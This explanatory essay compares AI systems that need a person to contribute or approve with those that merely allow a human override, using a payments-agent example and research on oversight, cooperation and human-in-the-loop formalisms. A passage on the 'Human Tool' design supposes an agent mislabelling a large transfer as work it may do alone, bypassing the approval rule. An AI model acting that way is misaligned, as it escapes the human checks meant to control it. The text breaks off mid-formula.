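# AI Systems That Require a Human Partner, Compared with Those That Allow a Human Override

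## What separates a required human from an optional one

Some AI systems cannot produce a result until a person contributes something or approves what the system proposes. Others run by themselves and let a person step in, but carry on if the person does nothing. The two kinds can look alike, since both may put someone in front of a screen with a button, and writers on AI often call both "human in the loop".

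A system has a *required partner* if it produces no result without a person's contribution or approval. A system has an *optional override* if it acts by default and a person may stop, change or reverse what it does.

A company's payments make a convenient example. Suppose the company uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using software tools. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares the bank transfers. A clerk works alongside it, and the company could arrange their work in three ways:

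- In the missing-facts version, each invoice needs a budget code that only the clerk knows, and the agent cannot prepare the transfer until the clerk supplies it.
- In the approval version, the agent prepares the whole transfer, but no money moves until the clerk says yes. This is a rule of *required approval*.
- In the veto version, the money goes out one hour after the agent prepares the transfer unless the clerk stops it. The clerk's power to stop it is a *veto*.

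If the clerk goes home ill, the versions that need the clerk to supply missing facts or approve payments pay nobody that day, but the version that only lets the clerk veto payments pays everyone on the list, including anyone who sent a forged invoice.

In its 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommended checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that developers already design agents to ask their users for approval as they work.

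### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary pictures a decision as a loop and describes where the person stands relative to it. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the phrase "in the loop" in *The End of the Loop*, found it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came later, as machines began to act by themselves under supervision.

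*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) classifies robotic weapons by human involvement, using definitions that DiNapoli still cites. A weapon has a human *in* the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human *on* the loop if it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human *out* of the loop if it does both without human input or interaction. By these definitions, the clerk in the payments example is in the loop in the missing-facts and approval versions and on the loop in the veto version. If the company dismissed the clerk and let the agent pay by itself, the human would be out of the loop.

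Human Rights Watch counted some weapons in the middle, on-the-loop category as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Similarly, if the clerk had two seconds instead of an hour to veto, the veto would still exist on paper, but the clerk couldn't use it.

Some writers now add a fourth position, "over" the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in this position sets objectives and reviews overall performance, much as a finance director sets spending rules and reads the monthly totals.

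People don't use this vocabulary consistently, partly because several fields arrived at "human in the loop" separately. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three lineages of the term. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses help to train the model. Their own definition includes anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data.

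Two official European documents define "human-in-the-loop" in almost the same words, but only the first requires a human to act. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as "the human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" and adds that this is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, presumably because somebody has to act each time. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI that the Commission had set up, defines it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". Because of the words "capability for", a clerk who can veto any payment but need not intervene in any meets this second definition.

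The other example comes from American legal scholarship. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count a human as in the loop whenever someone can intervene in an individual decision, whether to change it, approve it or implement it. They acknowledge that this includes people whom others would place "on the loop". The broad definition suits their purpose, which was to survey existing law. But it covers all three payment versions, so a company that told its auditors it had "a human in the loop" in this sense would not have told them what happens when the clerk is ill.

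### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to stop asking where the person stands and to ask what the person's action causes. Their definitions apply to a *decision process*, the whole chain of steps, human and machine, that leads from an input to a result. In plain words:

- A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce any output without that person's contribution.
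- A person is on the loop if and only if the process always produces an output by default, and the person could intervene so as to prevent, modify or override that output, or the process itself.

They call the in-the-loop role *constitutive*, because the person's action is part of the decision, and the on-the-loop role *corrective*. On this strict reading, a human in the loop is always a required partner, and a human on the loop always has an optional override.

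The default here is what the process does when nobody outside it intervenes, regardless of what usually happens. If the agent is so unreliable that the clerk in the veto version stops nine transfers out of ten, payment is still the default, because the transfer goes through if the clerk does nothing. A clerk in the approval version who has approved every transfer for five years is still a required partner, because no money moves without that approval.

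Baum and Laux compare the required person to a gate and the optional one to a switch. A closed gate holds everything up until someone opens it. A switch, like one on a railway line, can redirect a train, but the train keeps moving if nobody uses it.

When someone uses the override, the two roles briefly look the same. Suppose the agent in the veto version misreads an invoice and prepares a transfer of €9,000, and the clerk corrects it to €900. The €900 payment would not have happened without the clerk, who was therefore as necessary to it as any approver. Baum and Laux accept this and distinguish the roles by the full range of possible outputs. The person in the loop is necessary for all of them, while the person on the loop is necessary only for those that an intervention shaped. A record of a single payment with the clerk's name on it therefore cannot establish which role the clerk holds,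 because that depends on what the system would have done if the clerk had been away.

The definitions do not distinguish the missing-facts version, in which the agent lacks something it needs, from the approval version, in which it only obeys a rule. They also do not specify whether the task is impossible without the other party (hard dependence) or would only go better with help (soft dependence), or how many of the clerk's possible answers would change the result.

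In the definition, "person" is best read as a role, whoever fills it on the day. If either of two clerks can approve a transfer, neither is strictly necessary, but no transfer goes through unless one of them approves it. The company therefore requires an approver, and either clerk can fill that role.

### Routine sign-offs and silent watchers

Suppose the clerk in the approval version has 300 transfers to get through before lunch and clicks "approve" on each without opening the invoice. This is *rubber-stamping*, approving without judging. A clerk who does this may no longer seem to be in the loop.

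Crootof and colleagues recount that several definitions count a human as in the loop only if the involvement is "meaningful", and earlier writings by two of these scholars leaned the same way. Baum and Laux disagree. They hold that if a payment cannot take effect without a clerk's endorsement, the endorsement is a gate, however routine it has become. A clerk who rubber-stamps payments still fails to provide oversight, which they define separately. An overseer must be systematically prepared for the job and able to monitor the process consciously and step in where necessary, so as to reduce substantially the risks that the AI creates. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who review conversations between students and an AI, adopts the same division and concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight.

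Keeping the two questions separate seems better. A definition that included "meaningful" would class the payment system as automatic when the clerk is hurried and human-dependent when the clerk is careful, even though the system would halt in either case if the clerk stayed home. The causal definition correctly describes the halt and leaves whether the clerk's approval is worth anything as a separate question.

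The reverse case is a clerk in the veto version who reads every invoice closely, correctly finds nothing wrong and lets the hour run out. The clerk's careful work makes no causal difference to any payment, so by Baum and Laux's definition the clerk is on the loop.

That can seem unfair to the clerk. Baum and Laux argue that watching without intervening still certifies the output and changes what would have happened if something had gone wrong. If every invoice is genuine, a careful reader and a clerk who sleeps through the hour produce identical bank statements, but only the careful reader would have stopped a forgery. Much of what people want from oversight is that protection, which doesn't appear in the list of payments made. Any rule that requires only a human's presence in the chain will therefore favour a rubber-stamper who is necessary but useless over a careful watcher who is valuable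 but not required.

### Which process?

Baum and Laux's hardest case is a car that drives itself most of the time. It prompts the driver to confirm each lane change and stays in its lane until the driver does. It chooses a route around traffic, but the driver can override it. In an emergency, it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to react.

Whether a driver is in the loop depends on which function of the car is involved, so one driver can hold several roles in a single journey. The driver is a required partner for lane changes and has an optional override for routing. During emergency braking the driver cannot usefully intervene, but may be able to adjust the settings beforehand, such as how close an obstacle must come before the brakes engage.

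Even with much simpler machines, whether a human is in the loop depends on how the process is defined. DiNapoli uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the process is driving the car, including steering and deciding when to turn the cruise control on and off, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the driver who monitors it is on the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. Nobody operates the machinery that moves it between floors, so no human is in the loop if the process is only that movement. If the process also includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop.

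DiNapoli concludes from such cases that the idea is too subjective to govern anything, and that the US Department of Defense should replace it with "meaningful human control" over a system. He is right that the causal definitions do not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux's wording makes that decision explicit. Under it, a person is in or on the loop only *with respect to* some process, so a claim that doesn't name the process is incomplete.

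The boundaries of a process can be abused by drawing them too widely or too narrowly. If they are wide enough, every system has a required human, since somebody had to install the payments agent and put money in the account. Crootof and colleagues, who want regulators to notice such people, list the engineers, insurers, employers, inspectors and city officials who all shape what a self-driving vehicle does. Narrow boundaries can exclude people with real influence. Crootof and colleagues observe that when the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed to define autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, it left out everyone who builds or runs the systems that *recommend* targets. For the payments agent, the useful process starts with one invoice and ends when the money leaves the account, because that is when a wrong payment is either made or avoided.

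A payment process sometimes has to be divided before it can be classified. Many firms would let the agent pay bills below a set value, such as €2,000, by itself and hold larger ones for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of layering, with a human in the loop above the set value. The process as a whole then fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions. The clerk is not in the loop, because some outputs don't need the clerk, and not on the loop, because the process does not always produce an output by default. Treating small and large payments as two processes solves this. The clerk is a required partner in the large payments and has an optional override in the small ones if the clerk can stop them.

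### At once, afterwards or in advance

An optional human does not have to watch the system while it runs. Baum and Laux classify interventions by timing as synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory.

Synchronous intervention happens before the output takes effect, as when the clerk has an hour to stop a transfer. It doesn't have to be fast. If the bank sends all transfers on Friday evening and the clerk can look through them on Thursday and strike some out, that still counts, though days have passed. The European Data Protection Supervisor draws the same line in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recognises human involvement at the design stage, in real time and in later audits, and considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential because a person can still review what the system has done and step in before it affects anyone.

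In asynchronous intervention, a person reviews the system's work afterwards and changes how it will behave in future. For example, an accountant might go through last week's payments, find that the agent paid one supplier twice, and correct its matching rule. The correction protects future payments, but recovering the extra payment is a separate process involving a bank or the supplier.

Anticipatory intervention means setting limits before the system acts, such as a list of approved suppliers or a maximum amount per transfer. All design restricts what a system will later do, so Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory intervention from ordinary engineering by requiring that the person shape a process already in service, for a particular setting, and be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. A finance manager who caps transfers at €2,000 and lowers the cap after a bad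 month meets these conditions, but a software company that permanently fixed the agent's basic design before selling it does not.

Of the three, only synchronous intervention can change a particular payment once the agent has prepared it, so it is the only one in which an optional human can become necessary to a particular result. The accountant and the finance manager act on the process. Baum and Laux nonetheless expect anticipatory limits to matter more as agents spread, since agents may act too fast, too opaquely and too often for anyone to follow each decision. A ceiling works at any speed, but it lets through a forged invoice for €1,900 from an approved supplier. Someone has to look at that invoice before the payment is sent to catch the forgery.

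## Why some tasks need a human

The clerk in the payments example is a required partner in both versions. In the missing-facts version, the agent lacks the budget code, and in the approval version, only a company rule stops it from proceeding without the clerk.

If somebody connects the agent to the list of budget codes, the missing-facts version immediately stops needing the clerk. The approval version still needs the clerk, however much the company improves the agent, until somebody changes the rule.

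*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, the degree to which a machine operates without outside help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine may need a person because it lacks an ability, which limits its self-sufficiency, or because a rule requires one, which limits its self-directedness. In the paper's short history of drones, engineers first made the aircraft self-sufficient enough to fly steadily and follow a route, and then people had to decide what to let a drone do alone. A machine may therefore become more capable and still need a person as much as before, because people have decided to require one.

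Some rules exist only to make up for a machine's weakness. A company that requires human approval because its agent misreads one invoice in fifty may stop requiring it when the error rate falls. Other rules have little to do with ability. *Commercial Security*, a page hosted by Cambridge University's computer laboratory, describes separation of function, a principle Clark and Wilson found in business systems. Under this principle, no one may carry out certain functions or sequences of functions alone. A company that applies it to payments won't let even its best accountant both prepare and release a transfer, because a skilled accountant could still steal.

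### Hard and soft dependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for designing how people and robots work together. The method starts from what each party needs from the other, whereas many older methods start from how much the machine can do alone. The paper defines *capacity* as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself. An entity that lacks any of these is dependent. A robot that can find the refrigerator, open it and recognise a can of soda still lacks the capacity to fetch one if its battery is nearly flat.

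They use *interdependence* to mean the relationships that parties use to manage such dependencies in a joint activity. The dependencies may be hard or soft. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is helping with a soft one. A relationship can exist because a party lacks a capacity, or for what they call a regulatory reason, such as an authority that permits or prohibits an action. The framework therefore covers both the missing budget code and the approval rule.

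The word "competently" in the definition of capacity matters for current AI because an agent built on a language model can always fill in the budget-code field by guessing. If it guesses wrong, the transfer goes out with the wrong code. The company needs the clerk for a correct result, but the system can produce a result without the clerk, so by Baum and Laux's causal test the clerk is not in the loop. Lacking an ability does not make an agent stop and wait for a person, so somebody has to build it to do that.

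Fong's robot (2001), one of the systems that influenced Johnson and colleagues, was more reliable with an operator's help but did not require it. The robot drove around obstacles by itself, but it could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. When it was unsure, it would send its operator a picture and ask, for instance, whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, it decided alone.

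### What dividing up the work leaves out

Designers of such systems often list the steps of a task and give each to whichever party does it better. Johnson and colleagues object that this overlooks the parts people and machines do jointly. They cite March, Simon and Guetzkow's remark that if one takes the assignment problem literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". For example, two pianists can each take one part of a duet, but they still have to keep time with each other.

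Suppose the company has the agent read invoices and the clerk check them. The agent misreads €900 as €9,000 and passes on only the typed figure. The clerk compares €9,000 on one screen with €9,000 on another and finds no error. Both have done their assigned jobs, but to catch the mistake the clerk needed the original invoice and a warning that the amount was hard to read. Nobody would have thought to include that warning in either job.

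Johnson and colleagues ran into the same trouble in a 2013 contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a script, but the script failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. Pausing between steps did not help enough, since any failure still meant recording a new script, so the team let the operator change, repeat or skip each step. Over five runs of the hose task, the operator paused the scripts about nine times per run and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

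The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up, but this result does not separate the effect of the design method from that of everything else a good team does. The arm commands from the same runs are more informative. The operator moved the robot's arms with a convenient on-screen tool in 99 per cent of these commands and set individual joints by hand in the rest. Without that one per cent, the team would have failed three of the five runs, so how often a person steps in is a poor guide to how much the task needs one.

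### A table for the payments agent

To find the dependencies in a task, Johnson and colleagues draw up an interdependence table. Each row is a step. One column rates the party that performs it, and another rates a party that could support the performer. The ratings use four colours, whose meaning changes with the column:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step alone | Could make it more efficient |
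| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Suppose the company in the payments example needs the clerk for the budget code and also requires the clerk's approval. Some goods also go to a warehouse that records deliveries only on paper slips, which the clerk keeps. With the agent as performer and the clerk as supporter, the table might look like this. The last column is an addition to the method.

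| Step | Agent | Clerk | Does the step need the clerk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yellow | Yellow | No, but the clerk catches misread amounts |
| Confirm that the goods arrived | Orange | Orange | Yes: the clerk has the paper slips |
| Enter the budget code | Red | Orange | Yes: the clerk knows the code |
| Choose the payment date | Green | Green | No, but the clerk knows which bills can go out together |
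| Send the money | Green | Red | Yes: a rule requires the clerk's approval |

The bottom row shows why the extra column is useful. The colours rate only capacity. The agent can send money without help, so the colours make the clerk look useless at that step, even though the company requires one there. If the company scanned the delivery slips and shared the budget codes, the two orange ratings in the clerk's column would disappear, and the clerk would be necessary only because of the rule.

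Johnson and colleagues also recommend drawing the table with the roles swapped. A clerk can read an invoice, look up the code and type in a transfer by hand, so with the clerk as performer, the agent would save time but no step would strictly need it. The agent still depends on the clerk when it is the performer.

### What each party must observe, predict and direct

Each relationship the designer decides to support creates three kinds of requirements. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, knowledge and surroundings. *Predictability* means that each acts consistently enough for the other to rely on it. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does, through a command or just a warning. Johnson and colleagues derive the requirements for Fong's robot from one row of the table. The operator must be able to see the obstacle,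 the robot must reliably ask before it drives on, and the operator's answer must change where the robot goes.

The same reasoning applies to the budget code. The clerk has to see the invoice and notice that the agent is waiting. The clerk must also be able to count on the agent to ask whenever it has no code, because if it sometimes guessed instead, the clerk would have to check it every time. Finally, the transfer must include the code the clerk types.

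Approval requires more than a button. To make a decision, the clerk needs to see the payee, the amount, the original invoice and anything that failed to match. The clerk must also be able to rely on no money moving before the approval, and on the bank receiving the same transfer that was shown on the screen. The clerk can direct the agent by refusing or correcting a payment as well as by approving it.

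The agent has requirements too. It must detect whether the clerk has refused a payment or not answered yet. It must predict when the clerk will be at the desk, so that requests arrive before the bank's daily deadline. It also has to direct the clerk's attention, for example by putting the one doubtful invoice at the top of the pile. These needs arose only when the company brought in an approver. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person who gets a guide dog and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

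The designer aims to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships in the table. More information than that can make the work harder. A clerk with 300 transfers to approve before lunch, for example, would be worse off with every field of every record on the screen.

### Problems that no single agent can solve

The table relies on a designer's judgement about who can do what. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have a stricter test. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, describe a problem as

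P = ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩

where V is a set of variables that describe the world, Φ is a set of two or more agents with their possible actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. The problem *requires cooperation* if the agents in Φ can solve it but no single one of them can. In symbols, ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩ has a plan, and for every agent φ in Φ, ⟨V, {φ}, I, G⟩ has none.

This definition is slightly too demanding for a human and an AI. The payments clerk could do the whole job by hand, so the task has a single-agent plan and does not require cooperation in this sense, yet the AI cannot finish without the clerk. The test for whether the AI needs a human partner should be only whether the pair can solve the task and the AI alone cannot.

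Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, even if we already know that the agents can solve it together. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

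One half of the proof shows that the question is in PSPACE. This involves checking each agent in turn for a plan of its own, and each check is an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which is in PSPACE.

Deciding whether a task requires cooperation is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The proof starts with an arbitrary planning problem for one agent, who may or may not be able to solve it, and adds a helper. The helper has one action, which achieves the goal immediately but can be used only after the original agent has done something simple that it can do from the start, such as ringing a bell. The pair can now always succeed, and the helper can never succeed alone, so cooperation is necessary exactly when the original agent has no plan of its own. Any method for detecting required cooperation would therefore also determine whether an arbitrary planning problem has a solution, which is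 a PSPACE-complete question.

This is a worst-case result, and a small task like paying an invoice is easy to check by hand. But the result reflects an asymmetry that applies to tasks of any size. One working plan is enough to prove that an AI can do a task without a person, whereas proving that it needs a person means ruling out every plan it might find, and a failed attempt rules out only one.

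### Differences between agents, and the super agent

The most obvious source of required cooperation is a difference between the agents. Zhang and Kambhampati list three kinds, with examples from delivery and planetary exploration:

- Domain heterogeneity: the agents share a feature, but it can take different values for each. Two trucks both have a location, but neither can leave its own city.
- Variable heterogeneity: one agent has a feature that another lacks altogether, such as a rover's camera.
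- Capability heterogeneity: one agent has an action that another lacks. A plane can fly and a truck cannot.

A difference creates a need only if the task calls on it. Nobody needs the plane to move a parcel across town.

If differences between the agents are the only reason a task needs more than one, a *super agent* that combines all their features and actions can do the job alone. For example, a vehicle that both drives and flies can take a parcel from any address to any other. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016), in a later paper under the same title, renamed it the "transformer agent" and gave conditions under which one is enough. One condition is that the original agents can meet in a shared state, as the truck and the plane do at an airport. They also found that most of the test domains in a 2015 planning competition needed several agents only for efficiency, which resembles soft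 dependence.

Even a super agent fails when the need for a partner doesn't come from a lack of skills. In Zhang and Kambhampati's example, two equally able thieves want to move a diamond from one room to the next. Lifting it locks the door, and the switch that unlocks the door is in the other room. One thief must take the diamond while the other waits by the switch. A thief working alone would be locked in with the diamond, however skilled. The second agent could be a machine, so a task that needs two agents does not necessarily need a human.

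To become a super agent, the payments agent must acquire the budget codes and delivery slips that the clerk has. It would then no longer need the clerk, because that need came from a missing ability. A later section covers whether every need of this kind will end the same way.

Approval is harder to fit into the model. The natural way to represent it is as an action that the clerk has and the agent lacks, but this treats a prohibition the same way as a truck's inability to fly. The super agent would then gain the approving action too and pay invoices by itself. The model would no longer show a need for the clerk, even though an agent that approves its own payments breaks the company's rule.

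A modeller could instead specify that whoever prepares a transfer may not release it. One super agent could then not complete the transfer alone, but a second copy of it could give the approval, and two copies of the same AI may well miss the same forged invoice. To keep a human in the process, the modeller has to specify that the approver must be a person. Modellers can use the theory to work out the consequences of giving a person that authority, but not to explain why a person should have it.

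These models also leave out uncertainty. An action always has its stated effect, so an agent either can read invoices or cannot. The models cannot represent an agent that reads 49 out of 50 invoices correctly, which Johnson and colleagues would mark yellow, although such errors are a common reason to require approval.

The goal G is also fixed from the start and the same for everyone. But a real clerk may hold back a correct payment because the company is in dispute with the supplier. That clerk contributes a judgement about what the company should want. Later researchers model this situation with assistance games, in which the AI has to learn the goal from the person.

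### When good results hide a missing partnership

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, applied the idea of required cooperation to teams of one human and one AI. Their participants played Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup, with AI agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners. One kitchen required both cooks to make soup, while another let either cook make it alone but also let them pass each other onions. The researchers counted how often one player's action set up a useful action by the other.

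In the kitchen that required cooperation, teams that cooperated more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of the openings their human partners gave them, compared with about 40 per cent where it was required. These results come from four game-playing agents and a few dozen students, so the percentages won't carry over to office software. But whenever one party can do the job alone, a good result does not establish that the other contributed anything, which is why the correlation was weak when cooperation was optional.

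### When an AI should call on a person

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, turn the question around and give the AI the job of recognising when it needs someone. Their agent runs the whole task and calls on a person much as it would call on a piece of software. It breaks the goal into smaller steps and labels each one as work for the AI or as work that needs the user. A step needs the user under any of three conditions:

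- Capability: the step takes creativity, complex judgement or action in the physical world.
- Information: it depends on expertise, private facts or personal preferences that the AI cannot access.
- Authority: somebody has to take responsibility for the decision or authorise it.

The payments agent needs a person's information for the budget code and a person's authority for the approval, and it would need a person's capability if someone had to walk over to the warehouse. The needs for capability and information arise because the AI lacks something, while the need for authority arises from a rule. Counting preferences as information also covers some of what the planning model omits, because the person can then supply part of the goal.

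Tang and colleagues tried the system with 32 people, who planned trips or wrote story outlines and got better results than when they directed the AI themselves. Neither task had high stakes, so the experiment offers little evidence about authority in a setting like a finance department. The system also got its information about each user's authority from a questionnaire, with answers ranging from making every decision oneself to trusting the AI with all of them. That suits someone planning a holiday, but a company's approval rule has to hold even when the clerk would gladly leave everything to the agent.

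Another problem is that the AI does the labelling. If it wrongly labels a €40,000 transfer as work it can do alone, nothing in the list of steps makes it stop. Some reliance on the AI's judgement is hard to avoid when a task needs a human to supply a missing fact, because often only the AI can detect the gap. But when a task needs a human's authority, this design lets the AI decide when the rule restraining it applies. A company that wants the clerk to be a required partner would do better to have its bank reject any transfer the clerk hasn't approved, however the AI labelled it.

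## How much of the decision the human makes

If the bank rejects every transfer that the clerk hasn't approved, the clerk is a required partner but decides little. The agent has already chosen the payee, amount and date, so the clerk can only send the transfer or hold it back. A clerk who supplies one of forty budget codes has more say in the transfer, and a finance director who works out the month's payments with the agent, question by question, has more still. The process would stop without any one of these people, so all three are in the loop by the causal test, which doesn't measure how much each decides.

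*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of the human's share of an outcome, based on information theory. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once somebody knows everything the machine did. Suppose the clerk approves every transfer that the agent marks green and refuses every one it marks red. Anyone who can see the colours can predict the result, so the clerk's share is 0, even though no money moves without the clerk. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to autonomous weapons and found that the human's share is often low even when the design gives the human major functions.

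Their calculation needs good statistics about the person, the machine and the environment, and it assumes that none of these change. A company that is still designing its payments system has no such statistics, but it can ask which results the clerk's answers could change.

### A program that can ask questions

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses oracle machines to describe how much of the decision the human makes. The idea comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve at all. An *oracle machine* is an ordinary program that can, at certain points, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue once it has the answer.

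In this model, the human is the oracle. The program, T, contains all the rules for when to ask the human a question and what to do with the answer. The function f pairs each question with the human's answer. Together they make the complete system, T^f, so the same payments software with a different clerk is a different system.

Chiodo and colleagues call the human an "oracle" but don't assume that the human's answers are right or consistent. The human may guess, or answer the same question differently at different times. The developer has to write T without knowing what the human will answer. The human can also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output.

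Some questions give the person no influence over the output. The possible runs of the program form a tree, which branches wherever the human could give different answers. A question is *real* if its branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. "Which budget code?" is real because each code leads to a different transfer, but "Would you like larger type?" is not, because the same transfers remain possible whatever the clerk answers.

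Whether a question is real can depend on the other questions. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, a machine tries to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It first asks whether m is even. This question is not real, because n could still be any whole number whatever the answer. The machine then asks whether k is even. This question is real, because the two answers together settle whether n is odd or even. Without the first question, the second would have ruled nothing out either. An auditor therefore has to trace what the program does with the answers, because a list of the questions doesn't show which ones are real.

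### Three ways to use a person

Chiodo and colleagues match their types of human involvement to different kinds of *reduction*. Reducing one problem to another means solving the first with the help of something that already solves the second. Suppose a program has a helper who can only name the larger of two numbers.

- The program wants to know which of two invoices is larger, one in dollars and one in euros. It converts the dollars, asks the helper once and passes on the answer. This is a *many-one reduction*: the program asks a single question at the end, and the helper's answer is the final answer.
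- The program wants to know which of a hundred invoices is the largest. It compares two of them, compares the larger with the next, and so on through 99 questions. This is a *Turing reduction*, which allows any number of questions, with computation in between.

The program can solve a harder problem in the Turing reduction, even though the helper is no more capable. Chiodo and colleagues similarly argue that a system that can keep asking a person questions can solve more problems than one that asks once, even if the person's abilities are the same.

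They define three types:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions. The person can stop it but cannot otherwise affect the output. The machine by itself defines a *total function*, meaning one that gives an output for every input.
- In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real question, then stops and gives the person's answer as its output. This is a many-one reduction to the human.
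- In an *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit set in advance. This is a Turing reduction to the human.

The main example is a route planner. In the trivial-monitoring version, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In the endpoint version, the planner offers several routes, with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In the involved version, the driver starts with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the driver is travelling, works on the answer, then asks what the driver needs to bring, and so on. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so the planner couldn't ask them all at the start. It may suggest a train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

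The missing-facts version of the payments example doesn't fit any of the types exactly, because the agent asks one real question and then prepares the transfer. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out such intermediate cases. The agent could instead prepare forty transfers, one for each budget code, and let the clerk choose, which would be an endpoint action with the same result.

The same rearrangement works in principle for longer lists of questions. Suppose the route planner asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether to avoid tolls, and then computes a route. It could instead compute a route for each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers and let the driver choose from the list. The driver could get the same routes either way, and in computability theory the two designs are nearly equivalent.

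At five seconds a question, the driver finishes in under two minutes, whereas reading the list at one route per second would take twelve days without sleep. The questions are faster because each answer rules out half of the remaining routes, so the driver never has to look at them.

A driver who is only asked questions may say no to tolls without realising that this adds two hours, which a list of finished routes would show. A sensible planner would probably ask a few questions and then show the best three or four routes.

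### Do more questions make a system safer?

Chiodo and colleagues propose that involved interactions have the greatest potential for safety and transparency, because the person has more chances to bring in human values and to notice a problem before the machine finishes. Each real question also reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. They accept that a longer chain makes it harder to establish who caused a bad result, which matters for legal responsibility.

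Chiodo and colleagues also sort what can go wrong into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. The categories grew out of ethics consultations that one of the team held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Developers there repeatedly blamed problems on "human error" and therefore considered them somebody else's responsibility. The table lists the failures that the team considers most relevant to each type. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

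| Type | Likely failures |
|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Fatigue, automation bias, or too little courage to stop the machine; machine errors that pass unchecked |
| Endpoint action | A confusing or incomplete display; too little time; one biased judgement with no backup |
| Involved interaction | Unclear roles; fatigue and biases that build up; a machine that adapts to its user in unintended ways; many exchanges that change little |

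These pairings come from reasoning about the designs rather than from counts of failures in comparable systems. Still, the list for involved interaction casts serious doubt on the claim that asking the human more questions makes a system safer. Someone who has to answer 300 questions in a morning may pay less attention to each than someone who has to answer three.

Two case studies by Chiodo and colleagues, both endpoint actions, support the same conclusion. In one, two men brought firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025. An AI scanner had flagged them for a manual check, but the guards did not check them with a metal-detecting wand. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards were tired and had lost faith in a scanner that mostly flagged people without weapons. If so, more requests for their attention would hardly have helped.

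When Notre-Dame Cathedral caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call. A more precise message would have saved much of that time, and an automatic call would have saved nearly all of it, though it would also have caused some false callouts.

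There is also an arithmetical reason for doubt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, model a long task as a series of steps, each with at least a probability p of being correct if all the earlier ones were. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If the designer wants that figure to be at least τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

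L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

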